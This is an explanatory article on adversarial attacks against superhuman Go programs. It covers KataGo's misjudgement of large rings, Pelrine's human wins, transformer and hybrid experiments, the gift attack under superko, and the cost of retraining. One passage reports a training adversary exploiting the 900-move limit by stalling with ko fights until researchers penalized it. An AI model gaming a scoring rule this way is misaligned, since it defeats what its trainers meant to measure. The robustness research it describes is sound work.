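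KataGo's input includes liberty counts calculated by ordinary code, because earlier networks sometimes failed to notice that a very large group was about to be captured. The network therefore does not have to count every liberty itself, so if it still overestimates a ring's safety, the mistake probably involves something more complex than the number of empty points next to the ring. Wu has suggested that Go networks track roughly how many moves an opponent would need to capture a group. This number can be higher than the number of liberties, for example when the opponent must protect a stone before filling one of them. He thinks eyes may be a better place to look for double counting, because the network only needs to count to two and the effect on a group's safety is much clearer.

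Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, give two more reasons for doubt. A transformer network, which does not have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour, also loses to cyclic attacks, so the convolutional design cannot be the only cause. They also trained KataGo repeatedly against cyclic attacks and found that what it learned about one kind of ring did not carry over smoothly to rings that differed in size, position or the shape of the group inside. These differences matter little to a human defender. They should not have mattered much to KataGo either if the flaw were one simple counting error and training had replaced it with a correct general method. KataGo seems instead to have learned many partial corrections.

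Research on the inner workings of Go networks has not settled why KataGo misses the cyclic attack. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, which Haoxing Du worked on, examines how the program Leela Zero reads ladders. Du did not study the cyclic attack. She said that trainees who looked at a problem related to liberty counting had not got very far, though she thought a rough explanation of the attack was probably within reach. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) splits a network's evaluation into the effects of small combinations of stones. A professional player recognised some of these patterns and was puzzled by others, but the paper does not cover large rings. The comparison of activations by Wang and colleagues is still the most direct published study of the flaw.

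### Earlier blind spots

Go programs had known weaknesses long before the cyclic attack. ELF, for example, had trouble with ladders in its games against professionals. In a ladder, each side has only one sensible move at a time, but the sequence can last for dozens of moves, and a stone on the far side of the board can decide who wins it. Beginners learn to read ladders early, but networks trained by self-play often misread them even with thousands of visits, unless their input includes ladder information, as KataGo's does.

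Another weakness was the "flying dagger", a very complicated corner opening named after the professional Mi Yuting. Players have to find unusual moves to avoid falling behind in it. Wu added a large collection of variations to KataGo's training to correct this weakness. *Vision transformer*, another page on the researchers' website, reports that the team's transformer program, which had not trained on these variations, lost to the professional Ryan Li after going wrong in this opening. The program won the rematch, in which Li agreed to avoid the sequence.

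The trouble with rings was not new either. Wu says he noticed it around 2020 or 2021, and players already knew that programs misjudged the two-headed dragon, a ring that lives because its false eyes count as real ones. As *False eyes and snakes* explains, a false eye is an enclosed point that its owner may be forced to fill because the opponent can put some of the surrounding stones in atari. This usually happens because the stones around the point belong to separate chains. If those chains connect by a longer route, the opponent can no longer capture one part separately, and the false eye can count as a real one.

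This also helps explain how a bad counting method could survive training. Because it overcounts, it would rate a two-headed dragon as safe, which would happen to be correct. In general, though, networks that have not learned a concept err in both directions, as a poster in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* argued. They may give up on a ring that is alive or neglect one that is about to die.

After developers added these corrections, people could not reliably beat the best programs with ladders or the flying dagger. The flying dagger also requires a particular sequence of moves, while the cyclic attack works from many positions.

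Knowing that KataGo misjudged rings was not enough to beat it. In most games no large ring forms, so an attacker has to get KataGo to build one, surround it without causing KataGo to defend, and keep enough of the board for the capture to decide the game. Before the cyclic adversary, nobody had shown that a player could do this consistently. Wang and colleagues did not set out to do it, and they learned of the weakness only after training the adversary.

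## Can people beat superhuman programs this way?

Kellin Pelrine studied records of the adversary's games and then beat some of the strongest Go programs with no computer help during play. The adversary had needed its own network, a search, and a copy of KataGo's network to consult at every move. Pelrine is a very good player but not a professional. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* concludes from American tournament records that he had been a 6-dan amateur, roughly the equivalent of an international master in chess.

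### Pelrine's games

Most of the evidence comes from the KGS server, where Pelrine played a bot called JBXKata005 under the same conditions as any other user. The bot ran a custom version of KataGo, was ranked 9 dan, and was the strongest bot available on the server. Its operator had no connection to the research team. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games, according to FAR AI. He also captured the ring in the other game, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

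He then beat the same bot after giving it nine handicap stones. A top human player with that head start would win almost every game against any opponent.

| Opponent | Setting | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005 | 9 dan on KGS, even games | 14 wins in 15 |
| JBXKata005 | 9 dan on KGS, with nine extra stones | 1 published win |
| KataGo | 100,000 visits per move | 1 published win |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits per move | 1 published win |
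| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits per move | 6 wins in 9 |

Fifteen games are a small sample, but with 14 wins, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true win rate still starts at about 68 percent. Under the standard Elo formula, 14 wins in 15 corresponds to a lead of about 460 points, which is implausible for an amateur playing a bot of this strength.

The single wins at 100,000 visits show that the attack can succeed against that much search, but not how often. KataGo needs only a little more than 128 visits to pass the best humans, and in these games it used nearly 800 times as many. The team expected KataGo's network, which David Wu had recently trained for a tournament, to be at least as strong as the 2022 network.

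Pelrine did much better against Leela Zero than the adversary did. The adversary's search models its opponent as KataGo, so its predictions of Leela Zero's replies were often wrong. Pelrine had learned a general plan and could adapt it to the replies he got, which may explain part of the difference.

An older way to beat a bot is to replay the important moves from a game it lost, but this works only while the bot gives the same replies. The cyclic attack doesn't depend on a fixed sequence. In the LessWrong post's recipe for it, the last step is to fill the ring's liberties. A player who counts the capturing race will often conclude that it is lost, but should start filling anyway, because the program tends to play elsewhere instead of defending.

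This is why an amateur can win without calculating better than the program. The amateur still needs skill to keep the inner stones useful, stop the ring from escaping, and recognise the few threats that need an answer. According to the post, a reader who hopes to win this way probably can't.

Pelrine also had less access to his opponents than the adversary had to KataGo. On KGS he could not query the bot's network and had few of its games to learn from. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker could therefore develop an exploit on an open-source program and use it against a closed one.

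### Other players and later attacks

Other people soon copied the attack. Wang and colleagues list independent human wins against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. Tencent, the Chinese company that owns FineArt, has not released its code, so the win against it is an example of the kind of transfer they warned about. In the comments on the LessWrong post, Tony Wang also pointed to a player on the Chinese video site Bilibili who seemed to have beaten several versions of KataGo while giving them a nine-stone handicap. These accounts show that the method did not depend on Pelrine's talent, but they don't include win rates, so they don't show how reliably it works for other players.

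People could still win by hand after Wu began training KataGo on rings. Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries against the December 2023 and May 2024 networks and against their own transformer program. Pelrine reproduced attacks from this work by hand, including attacks on programs that had already learned to stop the original adversary.

### Ke Jie's claim

In August 2026 Ke Jie, who has won eight world titles, told viewers of a livestream that the best Go programs could now be beaten. He had lost all three games of a match against AlphaGo in 2017, and had once said that he would have little confidence against it even with three handicap stones. The Chinese business news outlet 三言财经 (2026) reported his livestream remarks in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式：“装弱智”*.

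Ke said that a player can win by pretending to be an idiot. The player makes messy, apparently senseless moves, the program follows along, and its position slowly collapses. He called this a bug in the program rather than a win by real strength. According to Ke, researchers first used very weak programs to beat strong ones, then found that people could do the same, even while giving the program nine stones. He added that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo in 2017 if he had known about the bug.

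Ke's reported remarks closely match the history of the cyclic attack, including the nine stones, although he did not name the attack in them. The report includes no games and doesn't identify the program, its version or the amount of search. It is also unclear whether Ke had won this way himself or was describing what others had done. His remarks are weak evidence about the programs of 2026.

His claim about AlphaGo is plausible, because programs with a similar design misjudge rings. But DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so outsiders cannot test the claim. His description of the method is too simple. Wang and colleagues wrote several programs that followed crude fixed strategies, and none did well against KataGo once it had the patch against early passing. The moves in a cyclic attack have to produce a particular structure on the board, even though they may look senseless to a spectator.

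### Shin Jin-seo's match

A month before Ke's livestream, Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called him the first human to defeat the program, but Pelrine had done so by February 2023. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) makes the narrower claim that Shin, playing with two handicap stones, was the first player to beat KataGo in an official game.

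KataGo ran on four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards, as 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) reported. It had 20 seconds a move, while Shin had five hours and then 30 seconds a move. He could resign only if he was at least 30 points behind or had lost a large group.

Observers described the value of the two stones differently. Lantz's *go lives* calls them a slight advantage, roughly one extra move at the start. *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*, from the Chinese news site 观察者网 (2026), puts Shin's initial lead at 18.5 points and his chance of winning at 99 percent. The two descriptions are compatible, since a move on an empty board is worth many points.

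But the 99 percent figure is misleading if it came from a program like KataGo, which learns to estimate winning chances from games between equally strong players. Few people in the Go world expected Shin to win the match. KataGo had beaten other professionals overwhelmingly with the same handicap, according to a Korean newspaper that 观察者网 cites.

Shin prepared for a cautious match, but KataGo's opening in the first game surprised him so much that he thought of asking for a restart. He said afterwards that "everything I had prepared" was gone within two moves. He avoided fights, but his lead shrank. At move 90 he made a small mistake and then had to kill a white group in the centre. The attack failed, and he resigned after losing a large group of his own.

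In the second game Shin chose the flying dagger, a complicated corner opening. According to 羊城晚报, he chose it because it fills a large part of the board with a known sequence, which leaves KataGo less room to catch up. Go programs used to misplay this opening, but Wu had trained KataGo on it years earlier. Shin said that his opening plan worked but that he later thought he was losing. He won by 4.5 points after almost five hours.

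The third game was calmer. KataGo changed its opening, and both players mainly built territory. Around move 80 Shin attacked, gained a strong position across the top and centre, and turned it into points. He then played safely, checking the score repeatedly, and won by 11.5 points after 221 moves (천, 2026, *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다*).

The scores are good evidence that Shin won very differently from Pelrine. If Shin began each game about 18.5 points ahead, KataGo gained about 14 points on him in the second game and 7 in the third, so it outplayed him in both but did not make up the whole handicap. In a successful cyclic attack, KataGo is usually far ahead until it loses a huge group all at once.

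The match reports attribute both wins to his caution, calculation and endgame play, not to a blind spot in KataGo. KataGo may still have made unusual errors, and ruling that out would take a close analysis of the games. But conventional play and a large head start are enough to explain the results.

羊城晚报 also describes a psychological problem that top players have against these programs. When a program leaves one of its weak groups undefended, a human opponent assumes that it has already found an answer and doesn't attack. That is usually sensible, but it is a mistake in a cyclic attack, where KataGo may be ignoring the group because it has misjudged it. Pelrine could exploit this because he knew when not to trust the program.

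### What counts as superhuman?

The LessWrong post started a dispute about how to describe programs that amateurs can beat this way. It originally said that Go had been "unsolved". Several commenters objected that a game is solved only when someone has worked out the result of perfect play, which nobody has done for Go on a full-size board. The author changed the title to say there were probably no superhuman Go programs.

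One commenter had called the original title and framing misleading for another reason. People carried out the strategy, but a KataGo-style training run had found it, using 7 to 14 percent as much computing as KataGo's own training. This suggests that Pelrine's wins owed much to that training run.

The author replied that players have always prepared with help. Someone who beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen with an opening trick from a computer, a friend or a book would still have beaten him, though the source of the trick might matter for the future of the game.

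The commenter accepted part of this but still objected to the word "unsolved", and raised a harder case. Suppose someone had a perfect simulation of Carlsen and queried it millions of times to find a weakness. The commenter argued that at some point it would be hard to say that the person was the one winning. The author answered that nobody can memorise a complete tree of winning moves, so the computer has to supply something more general that the player can understand and apply, and that people would call the same thing a strategy if a human coach had taught it. The author accepted that playing two strange moves that caused Carlsen to have a stroke would not count as beating him at chess.

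Shin's preparation supports the author's side, because he studies with Go programs and people still credit him, not a computer, with his wins against KataGo. According to 羊城晚报, he spends more than ten hours a day with the programs, and his moves match their suggestions 37.5 percent of the time, compared with an average of 28.5 percent.

But the comparison with ordinary preparation is inexact. The adversary trained against one particular opponent, which could not learn from its defeats. Carlsen would look for an answer after the first loss, while a program with a fixed network can lose to the same idea fourteen times. The training run also contributed a great deal, since people who already knew about the trouble with rings had not turned it into a reliable way to win.

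Because the exploit came from a computer search, Pelrine's results are weak evidence of how well people play Go unaided. Where the exploit came from matters much less to someone relying on the program. The search took a lot of computation, but it was done only once, and afterwards a strong amateur could use the result without a computer.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from different meanings of "superhuman". If the word means stronger than people in ordinary play, KataGo clearly qualifies. Shin's match supports this, because KataGo gained ground on the world's best player even in the games it lost. Pelrine's wins do not count against it, because they depended on getting KataGo into positions that almost never arise when both players try to play well.

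The title of the LessWrong post relies on a stricter meaning of "superhuman", that no human can beat the program. KataGo failed that test in 2023, when an amateur beat it consistently. Whether a program passes depends partly on what people know. KataGo misjudged rings in 2021 too, but it would have seemed unbeatable then because nobody knew how to exploit the flaw. A long record without human wins is therefore limited evidence that people cannot beat a program.

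A program could also pass that test and still make mistakes that people would not, though perhaps only another machine could steer it into them. Tseng and colleagues call a program "human robust" if no opponent can make it commit game-losing blunders that a human would avoid. This standard covers such blunders whether a person or a machine causes them. KataGo's failure to save the ring in the game that Pelrine analysed shows that it falls well short of this standard.

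## Do other programs and architectures share the flaw?

The cyclic adversary had trained only against KataGo. To test whether other programs had the same weakness, Wang and colleagues ran it, without further training, against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two open-source programs that follow the AlphaZero design. Both used enough search to play at a superhuman level. The adversary won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF.

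### Why 3.5 percent is a lot

A player without an exploit would have to be very strong to achieve even these rates, though they are far below the 97 percent against KataGo. Under the Elo formula, someone who wins 3.5 percent of games against an opponent is rated about 575 points lower. The world number one had 3,828 points in early 2023, and a player 575 points lower would still have been among the best 250 in the world. ELF is stronger than any human, so this result alone would suggest that the adversary is as strong as a top professional or stronger.

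The adversary loses to novices. A player of about 17 kyu has practically no chance of winning even one game in a thousand against ELF by playing normal Go. When the adversary did beat ELF or Leela Zero, it won by capturing a ring of stones.

The low rates probably understate the weakness. The adversary still predicted its opponents' moves as if they were KataGo, because connecting its search to the other programs would have taken a lot of programming. The team was not sure that better predictions would have helped much. Wu thinks it mattered more that the adversary had adapted to KataGo's habits throughout its training. Leela Zero might, by chance, prefer slightly different moves and so not complete a ring that KataGo would have.

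### Misjudged positions and lost games

For some programs, the only evidence comes from test positions. Someone sets up a board with a large ring of stones and checks how the program evaluates it. A serious misjudgement shows that the program has the blind spot, but not that an opponent could reach such a position in a real game that starts from an empty board.

Wu ran such positions through Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, another independent reimplementation of AlphaZero, and all three misjudged them as badly as KataGo did. A video on the Chinese site Bilibili showed FineArt and Golaxy, two strong closed-source Chinese programs, making the same mistake.

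| Program | Test positions with rings | Games lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | Misjudged | 6.1 percent to the adversary; 6 of 9 to Pelrine |
| ELF OpenGo | Misjudged | 3.5 percent to the adversary; reported human wins |
| FineArt | Misjudged | Reported human win |
| Sai | No result reported | Reported human win |
| MiniGo | Misjudged | None reported |
| Golaxy | Misjudged | None reported |

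Tseng and colleagues list Golaxy among the programs on which the attack works. Their evidence is that Golaxy misjudges positions, which is weaker support than the games against Leela Zero. But the claim may well be true, given what happened with FineArt. In February 2023 the team knew only that FineArt misjudged rings, and their paper that July listed a human win against it.

The private copy of AlphaZero that Timbers and colleagues exploited does not belong in the table. Their paper gave few details of how the attack worked. A researcher who worked on the cyclic adversary compared an example board from the paper with the adversary's games and thought the attacks were different, because the board did not look as if a ring had been captured.

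### Why convolution was the suspect

These programs are more likely to misjudge rings for a shared reason than for separate ones. One thing they share is a convolutional network, although for the closed-source programs this is a guess based on how nearly everyone built Go programs at the time.

Wu's liberty-counting hypothesis depends on how convolutional layers pass information between neighbouring points. KataGo adds layers that pool information from the whole board, but a pooled summary does not show which stones are connected to each other.

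A vision transformer handles distance differently. It divides the board into pieces called tokens. In every layer, each token can take in information from any other, and the network learns how much weight to give each one. It can therefore combine information about stones on opposite sides of a ring in a single layer. If local processing were the whole cause of the flaw, a transformer should judge rings much better.

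Nobody could confidently predict whether a transformer would do better. Wu said in 2023 that he had no idea and that nobody he knew had tried one in Go. Most studies of image recognition had found transformers modestly harder to fool than convolutional networks, but several disputed this.

### A transformer trained from scratch

Tseng and colleagues ran the experiment, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025. They kept a training recipe close to KataGo's but replaced the convolutional part of the network with a 16-layer vision transformer. Earlier researchers had trained Go transformers on games by humans or convolutional programs. A transformer that learned from KataGo's games might have copied KataGo's mistakes about rings. This one learned only from games it played against itself, so it could not have copied mistakes from another program's games.

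Training the transformer took 563 V100 GPU-days, roughly as much as the first KataGo took in 2019 and less than 4 percent of what the 2022 network took. The transformer was slower to train than a convolutional network, and weaker with the same amount of computation during play.

The transformer also had to be strong, because a mediocre program's losses would reveal little. The team used games against KataGo to estimate its rating at 3,877 with 32,768 visits a move, which *Vision transformer* describes as just short of superhuman. The 2022 KataGo network reaches that level with far less search. On the KGS server, the transformer ranked among the top players and beat several bots running KataGo.

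The team also paid for three games against professionals, with the program using 65,536 visits per move. It beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan professional, by 12 points. Against Ryan Li, a 4-dan, it lost the flying dagger game and won the rematch by 4 points. The rematch was close throughout, and Li had a small lead until about move 152. Three games are too few to establish a rating, but the results are consistent with the estimate that the program is about as strong as strong professionals.

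The original cyclic adversary, with no new training, won 2.5 percent of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. In the examples on the team's website, it won by 86.5 to 130.5 points and lost by 261.5 to 337.5. The transformer is well below professional strength at so few visits, but it should still easily beat an opponent that plays like a novice.

Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the transformer. The new version won 78 percent of games against the transformer playing at 65,536 visits. In one of them, the adversary claimed the centre at move 17 and had built its inner group by move 49. The transformer surrounded that group and closed the ring at move 248. It captured the stones inside at move 255, but the adversary played back into the empty space and formed a second inner group. By move 283 the ring could not escape, and the adversary captured it at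 move 335. Most of this adversary's games look similar, with small inner groups and little open space left on the board.

Pelrine beat the transformer by hand at the same setting. He made sure his surrounding groups had plenty of liberties, so the program would have to respond to the danger early to save its ring. It did not, and resigned at move 244.

The borrowed adversary rarely beat the transformer, just as it rarely beat Leela Zero and ELF. Further training raised its win rate against the transformer from 2.5 to 78 percent, even though the transformer was now searching 128 times as much. An adversary trained against Leela Zero would probably improve in the same way, although nobody seems to have published that test.

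### What the transformer result leaves open

The experiment rules out the simplest explanation, that Go programs misjudge rings only because their networks are convolutional. Tseng and colleagues go slightly further than this result supports when they conclude that convolutional architectures are not the cause. Wu's account could still be right about KataGo's older networks if transformers make the same error for a different reason. But that would be a coincidence, and a cause common to both kinds of network seems more likely. Of the remaining explanations, the team mainly suspects training by self-play.

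Distance alone also seems a poor explanation. The transformer misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11, where rings are much shorter than on a full-size board and information doesn't have to travel as far.

Depth might still matter. Attention can carry information between any two stones, but the network still has to determine which stones form a chain, whether the chain closes, and which liberties it has already counted. Sixteen layers may be too few to do this for a long, irregular ring. Tseng and colleagues accept that a much deeper transformer, or some other architecture, might judge rings correctly. This transformer may also have had too little training, but the 2022 KataGo network, with about 28 times as much, had the same flaw.

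### A hybrid that loses less often

A group at Academia Sinica in Taiwan combined the two designs in ResTNet, a network that alternates convolutional blocks with transformer blocks. The first version of the paper, *ResTNet* (2024), presented the design as a defence against adversarial attacks. The later version, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024), has a broader title but reports the same attack results.

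The order of the blocks mattered. On a 9 by 9 board, a network of six convolutional blocks won 54.6 percent of games against a set of KataGo networks, and one of six transformer blocks won 39.9 percent. The best arrangement, two convolutional blocks followed by a transformer block and then the same three again, won 60.8 percent. The researchers think that a Go network needs to recognise local patterns before it can make good use of information from distant parts of the board. This may partly explain why the pure transformer of Tseng and colleagues was weak for the computation it needed.

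On the full-size board, Ju and colleagues compared a network of ten convolutional blocks with a hybrid of seven convolutional and three transformer blocks. Both learned from a million games by strong human amateurs, not from self-play. The researchers took 24 positions that already contained a ring from the cyclic adversary's published games, and each network played the adversary 30 times from each position.

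| Measure | Convolutional | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Games lost to the adversary | 70.4 percent | 23.9 percent |
| Losses from its safest starting position | 20 percent | 0 percent |
| Losses from its most dangerous starting position | 96.7 percent | 50 percent |
| Average error about who ends up owning the ring | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Ladders judged correctly | 59.2 percent | 80.0 percent |

The hybrid lost less often from each of the 24 positions, so the improvement does not come from a few lucky cases. It was only slightly stronger in ordinary play, so general skill is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Attention probably helps a network judge large structures, and the better results on ladders, which also run across the whole board, support this.

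But the improvement was very uneven. The hybrid lost fewer than one game in ten from seven of the positions and at least 40 percent from seven others. The error figures are also less impressive than they look. The network rates each point from −1 (certainly white's) to 1 (certainly black's), and the error is the squared difference from the truth. A confident wrong answer therefore scores 4, and a zero, which means no idea, scores 1. The hybrid averaged 1.07, about as well as a network that always answered zero. It judged the ring almost perfectly in some games and was confidently wrong in others.

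The 23.9 percent figure is hard to convert into an estimate of how often the hybrid would lose complete games. Starting with a ring on the board helps the attacker, who normally has to get the victim to build one. But the adversary had trained against KataGo, and nobody trained a new one against the hybrid. Training a new adversary against the pure transformer made the attack far more effective.

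Both networks were also far below KataGo's level. Ju and colleagues measured their strength against small, ten-block KataGo networks, and Tseng and colleagues note that the work did not establish how strong the hybrid was. Some of the losses may just be bad play in a difficult position. The figures support Tseng and colleagues' conclusion that the hybrid is more robust but still vulnerable.

The convolutional network behind the 70 percent figure misjudged rings even though it had never trained by self-play. Large rings are also rare in human games, so a network can apparently miss them whichever kind of game it learns from. Ju and colleagues expect that self-play training would make the hybrid more robust, but they did not test this.

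### KataGo's own transformers

KataGo itself has since adopted transformers. According to its release news, version 1.17.0 (July 29, 2026) was the first official release to support them, and the new networks are stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. In August the project uploaded the first transformers to its public training run and began switching self-play to them. On September 15 the developers reported that training was going well, but the transformers were probably not yet as strong as they should be because of training problems. The strongest network with a reliable rating on the project's site is now a transformer.

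In the experiment by Tseng and colleagues, the transformer needed far more search than KataGo to play at the same level. That disadvantage has now disappeared in ordinary play.

There seems to be no published test of how the new networks handle cyclic groups, and KataGo's release news does not mention the subject. The ratings cannot settle the question because they come from games between KataGo networks, in which neither side is trying to set up a ring. The analysis service AI Sensei, which switched to the new networks soon after the release, reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that they make fewer misreadings in complicated fights. The company is describing its own product, however, and it gives no figures and does not mention rings.

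Even a good result would be harder to interpret than the earlier experiment. The first of KataGo's new transformers presumably learned from games played by its convolutional networks, since self-play switched to transformers only afterwards. Those games had included positions with rings since December 2022. If the new networks defended rings well, the cause could be the architecture, the extra strength, or training on those positions. Separating these explanations would require a second transformer that had never trained on the ring positions, and a new adversary trained against each transformer.

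## Did training KataGo on the attack remove the flaw?

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded to the cyclic attack by training KataGo on it. Since December 2022, a small share of KataGo's self-play games have started from positions where a cyclic attack is already under way. If the side with the ring fails to defend it and loses, the loss trains the value head to rate the position lower for that side. The first positions were hand-written, based on the cyclic adversary's games. KataGo's developers added more as players online found new kinds of ring.

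These games made up only 0.08 percent of self-play at first, and later a few tenths of a percent. Wu found that even this was enough for KataGo to start learning, because large rings are so rare in natural games. Each of these games replaces an ordinary one, so a bigger share would have left fewer ordinary games to train on. Tseng and colleagues later used far more attack games in their own experiment, and said they were more willing than Wu to give up some ordinary playing strength.

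Soon after the attack appeared, a poster in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* described two possible outcomes of training against it. Go programs might turn out like image classifiers, which can learn to resist one set of altered pictures and still fail on slightly different ones. Or a network might learn the weaknesses one by one until no obvious ones were left, since every attack so far had belonged to a clear category, such as early passing or rings. The network would need only a roughly correct idea of each, and search would work out the details.

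### The May 2023 network

After five months of this training, KataGo usually beat the original adversary. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website, reports that the May 2023 network won 1,882 of 2,000 games against it without search. The 2022 network had lost all 1,000 games under the same conditions.

Wang and colleagues then resumed training the adversary, this time against the May 2023 network. After another 1,155 GPU-days, the adversary won 188 of 400 games (47 percent) at 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, but it now built them in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

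A commenter on the LessWrong post originally titled *Go has been un-solved* imagined a network that cannot recognise rings in general. It could learn to defend against rings in the top left corner, and the adversary would switch to the top right. The network would then learn about the top right and forget the top left, and the cycle would repeat. The adversary's shift to the side of the board fits the first half of this prediction. There is no sign of the forgetting in the official training run, where each successful attack used a new variation instead of reviving an old one.

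### The December 2023 network

By the end of 2023, KataGo had a new network design and had trained on rings for a full year. Tseng and colleagues took the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it for another 1,098 GPU-days. Over several months, they replaced its opponent with newer KataGo networks as these came out.

The resulting adversary won 65 percent of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the researchers' website, describes one of its wins against KataGo at 65,536 visits a move. The adversary claims an area in the centre, which KataGo has loosely surrounded by move 98. At move 122, the adversary completes an inner group with two places where Black's and White's stones cut across each other. KataGo then closes the ring. It has a last chance to save the ring at move 210 but plays elsewhere,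 and the adversary captures the ring at move 217.

The adversary built nearly the same inner group in every game. Tseng and colleagues suspected that KataGo's training had left fewer ways to attack it, which forced the adversary to specialise.

Pelrine also beat this network by hand with this attack, at 512 visits, but only after more than 20 failed attempts, because KataGo kept detecting the danger in time. He finally succeeded by making a threat that filled one of the ring's liberties but looked like an ordinary attempt to capture nearby stones. The attack had become much harder for a person than the one that won 14 of 15 games on KGS.

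### The gift attack

The team also wanted to know whether the December 2023 network had weaknesses that did not involve rings. They took an early version of the original adversary, from before it had discovered rings, and trained it against the new network for about 1,700 GPU-days.

For a while, the adversary stalled by using long ko fights to drag games out to the 900-move limit, where the training software scored the board as it stood. The team worried that it would learn to reach positions that counted as wins at the limit but would be losses if play continued, so they began counting games that reached the limit as losses. That only reduced the stalling, so they penalized it more heavily than the worst possible defeat, and it stopped.

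The adversary eventually found a different way to win, and it beat KataGo in 91 percent of games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues estimate that this KataGo network is superhuman from 64 visits. They call the new method the gift attack because KataGo needlessly gives away two stones where it cannot capture one in return.

A simplified position shows how it works. X is the adversary (Black) and O is KataGo (White). This is one corner of a larger board, and White's outer stones are safe.

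```
7  O O O . .
6  X X O . .
5  . X O . .
4  . X O . .
3  X X O . .
2  X X O O .
1  . O . O .
   a b c d e
```

Black's group has one eye, the two points a4 and a5, and needs a second to live. It cannot make one by force. If Black plays a1, White connects at c1 and the group is dead. White does not have to play here at all until Black does. The attack works if White plays a1:

1. White plays a1. The white stones at a1 and b1 now form a chain with a single liberty, at c1.
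2. Black plays c1 and captures both stones. The new black stone at c1 has only one liberty, at b1.
3. White would like to play b1 and capture the stone at c1. But this would leave a white stone at b1 and empty points at a1 and c1, which is exactly the position before White's first move. Positional superko forbids it, so White has to play somewhere else.
4. Black plays b1. The point a1 is now a second eye, and the dead group is alive.

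The simple ko rule would allow the recapture, because it only stops a player from immediately undoing the opponent's last move. The gift would still gain White nothing, since the recapture would return the board to its earlier position. Under positional superko, the gift is disastrous because White cannot recapture.

White can get around the ban by first making a threat elsewhere that Black has to answer. That exchange changes the rest of the board, so playing b1 no longer repeats a position. The attacker therefore has to leave White few useful threats.

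In the example game on *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at 98 percent by move 24. The adversary later plays several stones inside KataGo's territory that should eventually die. KataGo first offers two stones at move 206, when this is still harmless, and then does so repeatedly in two places. At move 263, the adversary makes an eye at the top of the board, so its group will live if KataGo offers two stones there again. KataGo does so at move 344, and the adversary captures them at move 345 and makes its second eye at move 347. KataGo still seems to be ahead, but it makes the same mistake on the left side at move 366 and loses by 10.5 points.

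This is odd because KataGo trained with superko rules and its input marks the moves they forbid. But the input marks only moves that are illegal on the current turn. When KataGo offers the stones, the forbidden recapture is still two moves away, so the network has to predict that it will be illegal.

Wu found that the network's raw predictions for these positions stayed the same when he changed the superko rule, so the network was in effect ignoring the rule. His best guess is that it overgeneralised. The exact version of superko affects the right move in only a tiny fraction of positions, and similar shapes come up fairly often in ordinary games, where the moves happen in a different order and the gift does no harm. The network therefore learned that the shape is safe and missed the rare case where it isn't.

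Wu also found that older KataGo networks misjudged these positions, so the ring training probably did not create the flaw. The blind spot is only two or three moves deep, so search can correct it more easily than a mistake about a ring. Pelrine carried out a gift attack by hand when KataGo used a single visit per move. At 256 and 512 visits, he could set up the right shapes, but KataGo never offered the stones. The attack matters mainly because it shows that KataGo had a serious blind spot besides rings.

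### The May 2024 network

In February 2024, after the team had reported both attacks, Wu added positions from them to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues tested the same two adversaries, without further training, against the May 2024 network:

| Adversary | Visits per move | Wins against December 2023 network | Wins against May 2024 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic | 4,096 | 65 percent | 3 percent |
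| Gift | 512 | 91 percent | 0 of about 200 games |

The training clearly and quickly succeeded against known attacks. KataGo had needed several hundred million training steps after December 2022 to learn to stop the original adversary, and the cyclic adversary's win rate fell faster than the original's had.

The team then trained another cyclic adversary against the May 2024 network for 293 GPU-days, starting from the May 2023 adversary rather than the one KataGo had just learned to beat. The new version won 75 percent of its games at 4,096 visits and 56 percent at 65,536. The team stopped training while it was still improving because games against a victim that searches so much had come to require a lot of compute.

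The rings in the new attack are larger and more elongated than the original ones. In the example game on *Positional adversarial training*, the adversary starts with a wide, open framework facing the centre, then gradually scatters moves around the future ring while playing on the right side. By the time KataGo completes the ring at move 198, it can no longer save the group, and the adversary captures it at move 233.

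This attack was also easier for a person to learn. Pelrine used it to beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, eight times as much search as in his earlier win against that network. He succeeded on his third attempt.

The new adversary also casts doubt on the idea that KataGo's training had left only a narrow weakness. It won 35 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, while the adversary trained specifically against that network won 27 percent. The earlier training run had missed an easier and more effective attack. The team guesses that the earlier run advanced too slowly through its series of opponents and happened to settle on a variation that was hard to improve.

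### What the attacks cost

Each cyclic adversary was trained from an earlier one, so an attacker who already has the earlier adversary needs only the added training, rather than the total required to start from nothing.

| Network attacked | Added GPU-days | Total GPU-days | Total as share of network's own training | Wins at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2,223 | 2,223 | 10 percent | 97 percent |
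| May 2023 | 1,155 | 3,378 | 13 percent | 47 percent |
| December 2023 | 1,098 | 4,476 | 13 percent | 65 percent |
| May 2024 | 293 | 3,671 | 9 percent | 75 percent |

The shares come from Tseng and colleagues. They estimate KataGo's compute somewhat higher than Wang and colleagues did, so the original attack is listed here at 10 percent of that compute rather than 14.

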